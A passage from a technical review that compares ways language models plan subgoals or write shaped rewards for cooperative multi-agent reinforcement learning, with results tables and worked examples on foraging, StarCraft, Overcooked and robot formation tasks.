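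Papoudakis and colleagues classify rewards as sparse in foraging and dense in the particle games. The larger gains thus came where the environment gave less guidance, as one would expect if the plan mainly fills in missing rewards. Keddouri and colleagues saw the same pattern with QMIX and a different kind of shaping. Stable shaping raised the success rate by 12.3 percentage points in simple spread and from 0.1% to 95.9% in a three-agent foraging task.

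But the percentages from the two games are not directly comparable. Returns in simple spread are negative, typically around −30 in Keddouri and colleagues' experiments, and a small percentage change in return can accompany a large difference in success rate. In one set of trial runs, two settings had best returns only about 3% apart, but their best success rates were 76.5% and 88%. Zhuang and colleagues report only returns for simple spread, so the plan may have helped more in that game than it appears.

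The first version of the paper also included three maps from SMAC, where the planning function could only assign each unit to move, attack or stop. On some maps, MAPPO did about as well with these assignments as without them. SMAC's default reward is already shaped, so such a coarse plan could add little. The revised version of June 2025 omits these experiments.

### Removing parts of the prompt

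Writing out a strategy before the code evidently helped, at least with this model. Without that step, its planning functions for foraging were worse and more of them contained errors. Some were still partly right, since their returns were not always close to zero.

Without the state interpretation function, the model in one SMAC example tried to read unit information from fields that did not exist. When Zhuang and colleagues gave it the environment's raw source code instead, it guessed how many numbers described movement and where each unit's data began. Neither attempt produced a usable program, so the plan depends on a person first labelling the state correctly.

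### Rewards without a planning function

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the model to write a complete reward function for foraging, without the template of targets and bonuses. All three algorithms did worse with this reward than with the environment's own. The researchers then gave the model the results and asked it to improve the reward, over four rounds in total. The return stayed close to zero even with MAPPO, which reaches 0.99 with the original reward.

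The printed reward functions suggest why. The first gives an agent 10 points for every attempt to load next to food, even if the attempt fails. An agent earns more by repeating failed attempts alone than by collecting the food with its partner, because the points stop once the food is gone. The later versions, written after rounds of feedback, require both agents to load at once and raise the reward to 50, then 100, then 200 points each. But none of them checks that the agents are next to the same food, so the agents can load beside different pieces and earn the reward at every step without picking anything up.

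The bonus in YOLO-MARL has a similar flaw, as A's failed attempts to load X showed, but each failed attempt earns only 0.02 and the environment's reward remains part of the total. It is hard to credit the planning function alone for the difference, because the freely written rewards lacked both assigned targets and the original reward, and used far larger numbers. A fairer comparison would have added them to the original reward at the same small scale as YOLO-MARL's bonus.

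Zhuang and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a preliminary test on SMAC with sparse rewards, where the model wrote both a planning function and a reward function. The usual algorithms almost never won on the three maps, and the two functions together improved their win rates significantly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models at writing code, and later systems had more success with model-written rewards. In *LERO* (2025), for example, such rewards helped in most scenarios.

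### The missing hand-written rival

Every successful comparison in YOLO-MARL is between a plan and no plan. YOLO-MARL did not test a planning function written by a person or a hand-designed shaped reward, so its results show that extra guidance helps in foraging, but not that the guidance has to come from a language model. The rule printed in the paper sends both agents to the food closest to either of them, which a programmer could write in a few minutes.

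Related experiments give conflicting hints about how such a rival method would have done. In Keddouri and colleagues' foraging task, every form of shaping they tried raised success above 94%, even the unstable one that ruined performance on the simple spread task. The language model only set the weights of features that the researchers had designed by hand. They acknowledge that fixed weights chosen by a person would plausibly have worked too, but they did not test this.

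Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, did include a fixed shaped reward that involved no language model. It was potential-based and used three directions they had defined in advance. On an 8 × 8 foraging grid with two agents and two pieces of food, QMIX's return averaged over training was 0.52 with this shaping and 0.53 without any. Having a single language model choose the shaping once raised it to 0.55, and Wu and colleagues' full system, which tests and revises the shaping during training, reached 0.61. All four versions eventually reached the maximum return of 1.00. Their task was probably easier than Zhuang and colleagues', since its name lacks the usual label for games in which all agents must load together. Even so, the result shows that a shaped reward can look reasonable and still contribute nothing in foraging.

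A direct test would keep YOLO-MARL's bonus and change only the planning function. If a hand-written copy of the nearest-food rule did equally well, the language model would have saved some programming but added nothing to coordination. A second version that sends each agent to its own nearest food would test the coordination itself. In the example above, that version sends A to X and B to Y, and neither can load anything alone.

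## LEMAE: key states as subgoals, compared with a built-in dense reward

*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares LEMAE with a human-designed baseline, QMIX trained on SMAC's built-in dense reward. YOLO-MARL had no such baseline.

Like YOLO-MARL, LEMAE calls a language model only before training. The model identifies key states, which are situations the team should pass through on the way to its goal, and writes a short function that detects each one in recorded play. The learner then receives extra reward for approaching these states. Generating the key states and functions usually takes three calls or fewer. Three calls cost less than 30 cents at the GPT-4-turbo prices Qu and colleagues list.

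### How the model defines a key state

In the Pass task, two agents start in the left half of a 30 × 30 room. A wall with a door divides the room, and each half contains a hidden switch. The door is open only while an agent stands on one of the switches, and the team succeeds when both agents are in the right half. One agent therefore has to stand on the left switch while the other crosses. The second agent then has to find the switch in the right half and stand on it so that the first can cross.

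The prompt gives these rules and the format of the state, which consists of the agents' coordinates and a number for whether the door is open. The language model must return several key states that divide the work between the agents, a Python function for each, and a list of the state variables each function uses. Because the prompt includes the state format, nobody has to translate states into sentences.

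Qu and colleagues ask the model for functions because recognising a key state is easier than constructing one. Without the switches' locations, the model cannot write down the coordinates of an agent standing on a switch, but it can write a function that detects from the open door that an agent has found one.

In the self-check that follows, the model first reviews its answer against the instructions. A program then runs the functions on real states and returns any error messages to the model until every function runs.

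A function can run without errors and still contradict its own description, and the automatic part of the check can miss this. In the answer that Qu and colleagues print for Pass, the first key state is that agent 0 stands on a switch and holds the door open. But its function tests whether the door is open and agent 0 is in the *right* half, so agent 0 fails the test when it holds the left switch. This answer is from before the review, though Qu and colleagues say that the review changes little when there are no errors. The mistake is fairly harmless, since an open door with agent 0 on the right is also a useful stage of the task.

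### Rewarding progress towards a key state

After an episode, LEMAE finds the moments at which the team first reached each key state and cuts the recording there. Every step in a segment then earns a reward for approaching the key state κ that ended the segment:

r_int = d(sₜ, κ) − d(sₜ₊₁, κ)

Here d is the distance between two states, measured only in the variables that the function for κ uses. The learner receives αr + βr_int, where r is the sparse task reward and α and β are fixed weights.

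In a StarCraft battle between two marines and a zealot, an enemy soldier with a regenerating shield, the model's first key state is a shield below 60%. Suppose the shield goes from 100% to 80%, recovers to 85%, and then drops to 55%. The team reaches the key state at 55%, so the distances to that state are 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 and 0, and the rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.30. The marines' positions don't affect these rewards.

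All the agents receive the same reward. Qu and colleagues considered giving each agent a separate reward, but expected this to make training unstable, so they leave credit assignment to the underlying algorithm. The agents also never see which key state comes next. A key state is therefore a subgoal for the whole team, even if its description mentions a particular agent.

### The memory tree

LEMAE uses a tree to record the order in which the team reaches key states. If one episode reaches A and then B, and another reaches A and then C, the node for A has two children, B and C.

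The tree determines how randomly the agents act. At a key state with no known successor, they act with high randomness to try to find one. At a key state with d known successors, they act this randomly with probability 1/(d + 1) and otherwise mostly follow their current policy.

It also supplies a target for the part of an episode after the last key state the team reached. LEMAE picks one of that state's known successors at random or, if there are none, another key state from the tree.

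After the team first succeeds, LEMAE prunes the branches that did not lead to success. This matters in Secret-Room, a version of Pass with three rooms on the right, only one of which is the target. The prompt does not specify which one, so the model creates a key state for each room, and pruning later removes the irrelevant ones. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can also discard a better route than the one the team found first.

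### The random-walk argument

Qu and colleagues support the idea of key states with a calculation about a walker on a line. The walker starts at 0 and stops at N. Each step goes right with probability p > 1/2 and left otherwise. The walker gains 2p − 1 positions per step on average, so the expected number of steps to reach N is N/(2p − 1). For N = 5 and p = 0.6, this is 5/0.2 = 25 steps.

Now suppose that positions 1 to 4 are key states, and that after reaching one, the walker always steps right from any position behind it. The walker still needs 1/(2p − 1) = 5 steps on average to reach position 1. After that, a step to the left costs only two moves, the slip and the certain return. The expected time T from one key state to the next position therefore satisfies

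T = p × 1 + (1 − p)(2 + T)

which gives T = 2/p − 1, or about 2.33 steps. Four such stages take about 9.3 steps, so the total falls from 25 to about 14.3.

The walker has to pass through positions 1 to 4 anyway, so naming them adds no information about where to go. The whole saving comes from assuming that the walker behaves perfectly up to a position after visiting it once, which real learners don't manage. The walker also drifts towards the target from the start, but a team that has never earned a reward has no reason to move towards its goal.

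Above all, the calculation assumes that the key states are right. Suppose the model wrongly required the walker to visit −1 first. With p = 0.6, the probability of ever reaching −1 is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The other third of walkers would drift right and never reach it, so the expected time would be infinite.

### Does the shaping guarantee carry over?

For a fixed key state, the intrinsic reward looks almost like potential-based shaping, with the negative distance as the potential. The rewards telescope within a segment, so in the zealot example they add up to 0.45, the distance at the start, with no extra reward for the regenerated shield.

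The formula leaves out the discount factor, which is a small flaw. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that steps towards a fixed key state and back forever collects a total discounted reward of about 0.5, less than it would get for one step of lasting progress.

The changes of target are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line, the goal is at 10, and the model has also named an irrelevant key state at −5. Going straight to the goal earns 10 in intrinsic reward. Going to −5 first earns 5, and going from there to the goal earns 15, for a total of 20. A potential-based reward would penalize the agent for the jump in distance when the target changes, but LEMAE computes the reward for each segment separately. The agent cannot repeat the detour for more reward because each key state counts only once per episode, but its best policy may still change.

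Devlin and Kudenko's extension to changing potentials does not help, because it requires the same deduction. LEMAE also chooses the targets in hindsight, so the same move from the same state can earn a positive reward in one episode and a negative one in another, depending on what the team did later. The guarantee therefore does not apply to this reward, and only experiments can support its use.

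### Finding the first success

Qu and colleagues tested LEMAE on four sparse-reward tasks in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. The learner was IPPO, in which each agent trains its own policy with PPO. One of the tasks, Large-Pass, is Pass on a 50 × 50 grid. In another, Push-Box, two agents have to push a box in the same direction at the same time.

The main comparison method was CMAE, which Liu and colleagues (2021) developed because MARL algorithms still relied on exploration techniques from classical algorithms. CMAE chooses its exploration goals by curiosity and has no description of the task. The table shows how many thousand steps each method needed to reach its first success, and its final success rate.

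| Task | LEMAE: steps (thousands) | CMAE: steps (thousands) | Speed-up | LEMAE: final success | CMAE: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-Box | 159 | 972 | 6.1× | 100% | 80% |
| Pass | 153 | 2,115 | 13.8× | 100% | 75% |
| Secret-Room | 317 | 1,449 | 4.6× | 100% | 80% |
| Large-Pass | 447 | over 3,000 | over 6.7× | 100% | 0% |

Qu and colleagues describe this as up to ten times faster, though their own figure for Pass is higher. But the benefit may have little to do with coordination, because key states evidently help even a single agent find a distant reward. In single-agent versions of the four tasks, plain PPO never succeeded, while PPO with LEMAE succeeded in 96% to 100% of tests.

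Hindsight experience replay, an older method and one of several other baselines, treats states from recorded play as goals, like LEMAE, but picks them without a language model. It did poorly on both particle tasks where Qu and colleagues tried it, so the choice of states seems to matter.

Three baselines used a language model with the same task information:

- ELLM rewards the agents only when they reach a goal that the model has suggested. It learned more slowly than LEMAE, which also rewards progress on the way.
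- Eureka-si has the model write a whole reward function. It was about as good as LEMAE in Push-Box but failed in Pass, where the switches are hidden.
- ProgressCount combines a measure of progress written by the model with a bonus for rarely visited states. It did well on simpler StarCraft maps and worse on harder ones.

Eureka-si is a reduced version of Eureka, which normally improves its reward functions over many training runs. Qu and colleagues left out those repeated improvements because they would have used far more experience than LEMAE. The result therefore measures only a model's first attempt at a reward and does not show how well the full version of Eureka would do.

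### Against StarCraft's built-in reward

In SMAC, Qu and colleagues made the task reward fully sparse, so the team earned it only by eliminating every enemy. They added LEMAE to QMIX and compared it with QMIX-DR, their name for plain QMIX with SMAC's built-in dense reward. Before scaling, that reward gives one point per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for a win, according to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

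The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final win rate over five random seeds. Among the methods that do not use a language model, LAIES performed best on the sparse reward. It relies on state variables that a person selects.

| Map | Armies | LEMAE | QMIX-DR | LAIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 2 marines against 1 zealot | 100 ± 1% | 100 ± 1% | 73 ± 24% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 units against the same 9 | 98 ± 2% | 99 ± 1% | 89 ± 9% |
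| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 83 ± 7% | 66 ± 16% | 10 ± 12% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines against 6 | 74 ± 8% | 78 ± 8% | 68 ± 10% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 units against 9 | 73 ± 14% | 73 ± 7% | 45 ± 35% |
| MMM2 | 10 units against 12 | 89 ± 8% | 90 ± 5% | 62 ± 25% |

LEMAE has one clear lead over QMIX-DR, of 17 percentage points on 3s_vs_5z, though even that is only about twice its standard error. The averages are equal on 2m_vs_1z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QMIX-DR leads by one point on 1c3s5z and MMM2 and by four on 5m_vs_6m, but these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

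The key states may explain why the results are so close. For 2m_vs_1z, the language model's three key states are that the zealot's shield is below 60%, its health is below 60%, and its health is below 5%. The marines approach all three by damaging the zealot, which already earns the built-in reward. On this map, the model largely reproduced the human-designed reward and did not give either marine a separate role.

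LEMAE's lead on 3s_vs_5z may come from a known flaw in the built-in dense reward. Stalkers shoot from a distance and win by repeatedly firing and retreating, which gives the zealots' shields time to regenerate. The agents can then earn points for damaging the same shields again. On this map, a learner described in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) soon won almost every battle, then discovered the exploit, and its return rose while its win rate fell. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, reports the same behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which mentions that the exploit was later patched.

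LEMAE's reward would not encourage this behaviour, because it subtracts regenerated shield points within a segment and counts each key state only once. If QMIX-DR learned from the unpatched reward, LEMAE may have outperformed it because LEMAE's reward telescopes, a property a person could have added without a language model. Training QMIX on a potential-based version of the damage reward would test this explanation.

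LEMAE also received more map-specific tuning than the dense reward. Samvelyan and colleagues, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), recommend the same default reward for every map. Qu and colleagues set LEMAE's weight α to 1, 10 or 50 depending on the map. On the two hardest maps, they also replaced the tree with a single chain of key states, which worked better.

They report that LEMAE also matched or exceeded QMIX-DR on SMACv2, a version with more randomness. Its advantage over the sparse-reward baselines is weaker evidence there. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), ordinary algorithms performed better with sparse rewards on SMACv2 than on the original maps, possibly because the randomness made them explore more widely. The baselines' difficulties on the original maps appear to be real, since *Credit Assignment and Efficient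 Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) reports that MASER and another exploration method, FoX, also struggled when the only reward came at the end of the battle.

Qu and colleagues also found that LEMAE did about as well as human-designed dense rewards outside StarCraft, in a version of Pass with image observations and on two simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents. In SMAC, LEMAE learned better with the built-in reward than with the sparse reward, so the human-designed reward evidently contained some useful guidance that the key states lacked.

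### Missing and misleading key states

Removing either the intrinsic reward or the memory tree substantially reduced performance. Qu and colleagues also deleted a quarter or half of the key states in some runs and added distractors in others. Each distractor rewarded the team for bringing a randomly chosen state variable to zero. The percentages in the column headings are relative to the original number of key states.

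| Map | Original | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 50% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 89% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 83% | 80% | 57% | 80% | 66% |
| MMM2 | 89% | 89% | 79% | 86% | 79% |

On 1c3s5z, losing half the key states made almost no difference. Many were probably redundant, since Qu and colleagues ask for more than two per enemy in SMAC. On 3s_vs_5z, the same loss reduced the win rate to 57% (standard deviation 28 points), below QMIX-DR's 66%. LEMAE's one clear advantage over the built-in reward depends on a fairly complete set of key states.

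The distractors are a mild test because a random variable has no consistent connection to the task. A language model is more likely to make plausible mistakes, such as choosing a key state that rewards the team for attacking the wrong enemy first, and these could mislead the team more persistently.

### Does the model remember the benchmark?

SMAC and its reward had been public for years when Qu and colleagues ran these experiments, so GPT-4-turbo's training data may have included both. If so, the model could have learned in training that damaging enemies earns reward, instead of inferring it from the prompt.

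To test whether LEMAE needs a benchmark that the language model has already seen, the researchers invented a task called River. Alice and Bob have to cross a 30 × 30 field divided by two rivers, with a mountain blocking one corner. Alice is afraid of water and can cross only while Bob stands in the river as a bridge. LEMAE also learned this task efficiently, so it does not need a familiar benchmark. But River resembles well-known river-crossing puzzles, and its prompt has to explain the unusual rule about Bob.

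River does not resolve the same doubt about the StarCraft result, because Qu and colleagues did not compare LEMAE with a human-designed reward in River. A stronger test would have a person and a language model each design guidance from the same rules for a new game in which damage is a poor guide to winning.

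## Language models that write the rewards, tested against hand-designed shaping

YOLO-MARL and LEMAE use a language model to pick targets and then turn those targets into extra reward. The model can instead write the reward directly, leaving all the planning to the learners. Zhuang and colleagues tried this in foraging, but it failed even after several rounds of feedback. Other reward searches have done much better, and a few include a hand-designed reward for comparison.

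### How a reward search works

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that much of this work adapts. GPT-4 reads a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with the existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and scores it on the task itself, for instance by how often the robot succeeds. GPT-4 then receives the best function, with a summary of how each of its components changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs.

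The human-written rewards were a strong baseline because the researchers who designed the 29 tasks had written them, and Ma and colleagues kept learning settings that suited them. Eureka did at least as well on 24 tasks, the 83% that the paper's abstract counts as wins. But each task had a single learner, so the experiments did not test how to decide which agent to reward.

Eureka keeps only the best candidate from each round. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) instead lets a tool-using agent look up every earlier reward, with its training curves and error messages, and decide what to try next. With the same number of candidates, the agent raised the success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks by 29.9% over the average of earlier search methods.

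The comparison with human designers came later for teams. In January 2026, *The End of Reward Engineering* still listed it as an experiment to run, and recommended using tasks where reward design is known to be difficult.

### A first search for team rewards

Urgun and Gungor published a reward search for Overcooked in March 2026. Their learner is MAPPO, but each cook i learns from its own reward

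r̃ᵢ = r + λpᵢ

where r is the shared reward for deliveries, pᵢ is the amount that the model-written program pays cook i, and λ is a fixed weight. This departs from the usual setting, since Amato defines cooperative MARL by a single joint reward. If a learner adds all the bonuses together, as YOLO-MARL does, it makes no difference which agent earned them. Here it does.

Each program must be deterministic, keep its rewards within bounds and handle missing data. The search trains a new team from scratch with each valid program and keeps the program whose team collects the most reward from deliveries. Rewarding useless events therefore does not improve a program's chance of being selected.

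The language model also receives three measurements of each program. One is the payoff imbalance, which for two cooks is

Δ = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

where Sᵢ is the discounted total of the extra reward paid to cook i. It is 0 if both receive the same and 1 if one cook receives everything. The other two are the correlation between the cooks' bonuses over time and the degree to which one cook's actions predict the other's.

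The table gives the mean return from deliveries and its standard deviation.

| Layout | MAPPO baseline | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |

The gains are large, but the standard deviations are across evaluation games, so they don't show how much the result would change if another team were trained with the same reward. Urgun and Gungor also did not test hand-designed shaping as a separate condition, so their results show only that the search improved on its starting point. YOLO-MARL's result in foraging was limited in the same way.

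In Forced Coordination, the payoff imbalance in the programs' bonuses fell from one generation to the next while the return rose. Urgun and Gungor suggest that the later programs gave useful guidance to both cooks, while earlier ones had concentrated it on one. The trend alone cannot establish this, because many other things changed between those programs.

Wu and colleagues split this kind of search between two language models. One looks for coordination failures in the team's results and behaviour, and the other proposes shaping to correct them.

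### The divided kitchen under two allocations

A calculation with Overcooked's built-in bonuses (3 points per potted ingredient, 3 per dish and 5 per cooked soup) shows why the way bonuses are divided between cooks could matter. The table covers one soup in Forced Coordination under two allocations. In the first, the default, each cook receives the bonuses for their own actions. In the second, both cooks receive every bonus in full.

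| Event | Paid to the acting cook: left / right | Shared: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Left cook passes three onions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Right cook puts them in a pot | 0 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| Left cook picks up a dish | 3 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Right cook picks up the soup | 0 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Total before delivery | 3 / 14 | 17 / 17 |

Ignoring discounting, the payoff imbalance under the first allocation is 11/17, or about 0.65. But the order of the bonuses matters more than the totals. The left cook has to act first, but it earns no bonus for handling onions. Its only bonus is for the dish, and that becomes available once the kitchen needs a dish, which requires onions in a pot. The right cook has large bonuses but can't earn any until onions arrive on the counter.

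Sharing the bonuses closes this gap. If the right cook pots an onion ten steps after the left cook passed it, the left cook receives 3 points, worth about 2.7 at the moment of the pass with a discount factor of 0.99. The left cook can then learn that passing onions is useful before a soup is finished. If each cook received half of every bonus, the amounts would be smaller but the order would stay the same.

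Sharing the bonuses brings back some of the credit assignment problem. The left cook receives 3 points when the right cook pots an onion, even if the left cook is walking into a wall at the time. This does little harm in Forced Coordination, since the bonuses stop if the left cook stops passing. But in an open kitchen, where one cook can make a whole soup, a shared bonus could encourage the other to do nothing.

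A comparison with hand-designed shaping can therefore be misleading. If a model-written reward easily beats the built-in bonuses in Forced Coordination, the model may have found a good way to guide the cooks, or its program may simply have given both of them the bonuses, which a person could do in one line of code. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to add a baseline in which both cooks receive the built-in bonuses.

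### One reward for several kitchens and battles

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tested whether one model-written reward can serve a whole family of tasks. The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could read the simulator's code, write its own analyses of recorded games, and test drafts in up to two full training runs per candidate. It wrote six candidate rewards for Overcooked and six for SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. Urgun trained teams with each candidate on three development scenarios, and a fixed rule picked the one with the largest average improvement over the built-in reward. Urgun then used that reward, unchanged, to train new teams on scenarios the model had not seen.

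Two simpler searches serve as comparisons in SMAX. One gives the language model standard training reports, and the other is based on Eureka. The table shows the mean win rate in the unseen battles and its standard error over ten seeds.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 27.3 ± 1.0% | 74.6 ± 1.8% |
| Eureka-inspired search | 87.6 ± 0.9% | 70.8 ± 0.9% |
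| Search with standard reports | 91.2 ± 0.7% | 77.1 ± 0.9% |
| GARDEN | 96.1 ± 0.9% | 83.6 ± 0.9% |

With outnumbered marines, all three model-written rewards beat the built-in one by at least 60 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence against a hand-designed reward than LEMAE's near-tie on the original SMAC. The built-in reward, which agents earn by reducing enemy health, evidently guides them poorly in this battle, at least within the training budget of five million steps. In the second battle, however, the Eureka-inspired reward did worse than the built-in one.

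The ranking of the three searches is less certain because Urgun ran each only once. GARDEN also used 155 calls to the model, while the other two used 18 each, so its lead may be partly due to the extra calls.

In Overcooked, GARDEN raised the return over the built-in shaping by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and by 52.5% in Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a counter in the middle. The built-in shaping rewards only the cook who performs an action. In Forced Coordination, the left cook therefore gets nothing for passing onions, so this may be a weak baseline. Urgun also reports only percentages of the baseline return, and the improvement means much less if the baseline team served very few soups. The SMAX result is more convincing until someone repeats the Overcooked comparison with bonuses shared between the cooks.

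In one development run, the model changed the allocation of reward on its own. In a battle of five marines against six, marines trained with a draft reward won 22 of 256 games. After examining records of the fighting, the model removed the penalties for individual deaths and kept a shared term for preserving the team. Marines trained with the new draft won 238 games. The change makes sense because a marine penalized for its own death can do better by letting the others take the enemy's fire. But the model revised several other terms at the same time, so this change may not explain the whole improvement.

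### LCA: comparing states from each agent's side

A language model can also guide rewards without writing any code. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) call their method LLM-guided credit assignment (LCA). They have the model compare the states before and after a move, with one agent labelled "ego" and the others "teammate", and ask whether the ego agent's action helped the team.

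The prompt also includes the assumption that the teammate will take the best action available. Without it, each agent might keep changing its plan to suit the other's latest move. In a game with two switches, for example, both agents could hesitate forever over which one to take.

A network for agent i learns a score σᵢ for every state. It fits the scores so that the probability of the model preferring state b to state a is

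P = 1 / (1 + e^−(σᵢ(b) − σᵢ(a)))

The reward for moving from a to b is the difference σᵢ(b) − σᵢ(a). Suppose the model compares a and b four times. If it prefers b three times, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it prefers each state twice, the best-fitting difference is 0, so the move gives no reward. Contradictory answers weaken the reward instead of pointing the agent in an arbitrary direction.

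Lin and colleagues tested this with artificial errors. In the two-switch game, rewards based on single answers with 70% accuracy failed to train a useful policy. With four answers per pair and 80% accuracy, the team reached the best possible return.

The reward resembles potential-based shaping with a separate potential for each agent, but it leaves out the discount factor, as LEMAE does, and gives no reward to an agent that stands still. The second difference matters more in a team. If a teammate makes the situation worse while an agent waits, the agent's score falls without lowering its reward. When the agent then helps to repair the damage, it is rewarded for the full improvement. Its rewards no longer telescope, so the guarantee for Nash equilibria does not strictly apply.

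Lin and colleagues used three games and three seeds. In the first game, two agents must throw two switches to open a door. In the second, one agent heals victims while the other clears rubble blocking the way to some of them. In the third, five pistons push a ball across the screen. With rankings from GPT-4o, the teams reached the best return within 250,000 steps in the first game and 210,000 in the second, and learned faster than with the default rewards.

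These defaults are weak baselines. The individual version gives an agent 1 point for throwing a switch, clearing rubble or healing a victim. Lin and colleagues call their hand-crafted rewards dense in the introduction, but later attribute the poor results to sparsity. Agents received no reward for approaching a switch, and the piston game had no individual reward.

Lin and colleagues made a much better comparison by replacing LCA's language model with a hand-written ranking rule and keeping everything else the same. In the switch game, agents reached the best return with either the rule or GPT-4o. In the piston game, they learned slightly more slowly with GPT-4o because it had trouble with the physics. They learned slightly faster with GPT-4o in the rubble game, where the rule made an agent ignore harmless rubble beside it and go straight to the rubble that blocked a passage.

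So a person could supply the rankings about as well as GPT-4o. The improvement came from giving each agent its own dense reward, which did not depend on a language model. In the rubble game, GPT-4o also had help from its prompt, which identified the pieces blocking the only passage to a room.

### LAMARL: a reward with a policy attached

Zhu and colleagues applied model-written rewards to a larger team, 30 simulated robots that spread out evenly over the shape of a letter. The model-written reward pays 1 if a robot is inside the shape, avoids collisions and has finished exploring nearby free space, and 0 otherwise. The model also writes a simple preliminary policy, which pulls robots into the shape, pushes them away from neighbours and matches their speeds. During training, the learner maximises

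Q − α(a − a_prior)²

where Q is the estimated value of the robot's action a, and a_prior is the action that the preliminary policy would take. The weight α determines how closely the robot follows that policy.

LAMARL's robots covered an average of 58.4% of the shape across 26 letters, compared with 56.3% for robots with a hand-designed reward and 58.2% for a carefully hand-built controller. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations of about 7 percentage points. Only LAMARL had the preliminary policy, so the comparison does not separate the policy's effect from that of the reward.

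The results for the letter R give a rough idea of what the reward contributes alone. Without the preliminary policy, robots trained on the model-written reward reached an unevenness score of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the hand-designed reward (lower is better). The gap is too small to favour the human design, but there is no sign that the model's reward was better. For L and T, the robots still collided after 4,000 episodes without the preliminary policy, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward was too simple for some shapes.

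The preliminary policy clearly helped, making learning a little under twice as fast on average. The paper's abstract reports a 185.9% average improvement in sample efficiency, but that figure is a ratio of training times. For R, for example, training took 1,360 episodes without the policy and 720 with it, which the paper lists as 188.9%. The policy also required human preparation. OpenAI's o1-preview produced correct functions in 68.5% of 200 attempts, but in only 2.5% without the ready-made helper functions that Zhu and colleagues supplied.

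### Subtasks that still needed shaping

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, studies teams whose division of labour is unambiguous and specified without a language model. Each agent's task is a finite automaton, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8". The tokens lie in rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button, so an agent may have to interrupt its own task to let a teammate through. Every agent sees the current state of all the tasks, and the team receives a reward only when all of them are complete.

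Every version without shaping got stuck in suboptimal solutions, in tests with teams of two and four agents and five seeds on each of four layouts. The agents had exact information about what each of them had to do but still did not learn to do it reliably. With shaping, the best two-agent versions completed about 86% of the tasks on one layout and 87% on the other.

The shaping rewards each agent for finishing its own task, but because it is potential-based, an agent cannot gain in the long run by finishing and leaving its teammates stuck behind a door. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent receives 0.99 for finishing and loses 0.01 on every later step until the episode ends. If the team never finished and the episode never ended, these losses would exactly cancel the bonus. In recorded games, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button so that its teammate could take a shorter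 route.

The division of labour still mattered once the shaping was in place. After training, the agents' value estimates can be used to rank the possible task assignments. On the four-agent layout where the agents start in different rooms, choosing the top-ranked assignment instead of a random one raised success from 76.4% to 83.0% on tasks that require reaching some tokens and avoiding others. On the more symmetrical layouts, it made almost no difference. Decomposition can therefore complement shaping, which here made the assigned tasks learnable.

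## L2M2: a central planner that directs navigation step by step

In *L2M2* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025), a language model directs the agents throughout training and play. At intervals, the model tells each agent where to go next, and policies trained with QMIX make the individual moves. The researchers wanted to avoid defining subtasks by hand and training a new manager for each task, as developers of earlier systems with a manager agent had to do. Their planner is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, which they used without further training.

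The L2M2 experiments cover only navigation, where the whole team has to reach the same goal, so the results are better evidence about choosing a route than about dividing up work.

### One planning cycle

L2M2's state translation gives the planner five pieces of information:

- the position of every agent
- the obstacles in eight directions
- the moves available
- the current distances to the goal
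- the distance that would remain after each available move

Suppose one of four agents stands at (40, 40), the goal is at (100, 100), and each planner move changes one or both coordinates by 8. Obstacles block the moves north and south. The agent is 84.9 from the goal in a straight line, and the prompt would list these options:

| Available move | New position | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | (48, 48) | 73.5 |
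| East | (48, 40) | 79.4 |
| North-west | (32, 48) | 85.6 |
| South-east | (48, 32) | 85.6 |
| West | (32, 40) | 90.7 |
| South-west | (32, 32) | 96.2 |

The same prompt covers the other three agents and specifies the answer format. The model returns a move for every agent in a single reply, which takes less computation than a separate call for each. Geng and colleagues limited the reply to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so the model has little room to reason step by step.

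A program then checks that the reply has the right format and that every chosen move is available. If the model had sent this agent north, the program would add a description of the error to the prompt and ask again. Neither check tests whether a move is sensible, so an available move into a dead end passes both. SAMA's planner, by contrast, revises a subgoal that an agent has failed to reach.

Each agent receives its subgoal as part of its observation and makes its own, much smaller moves towards it. As Geng and colleagues define it, the reward for agent i is

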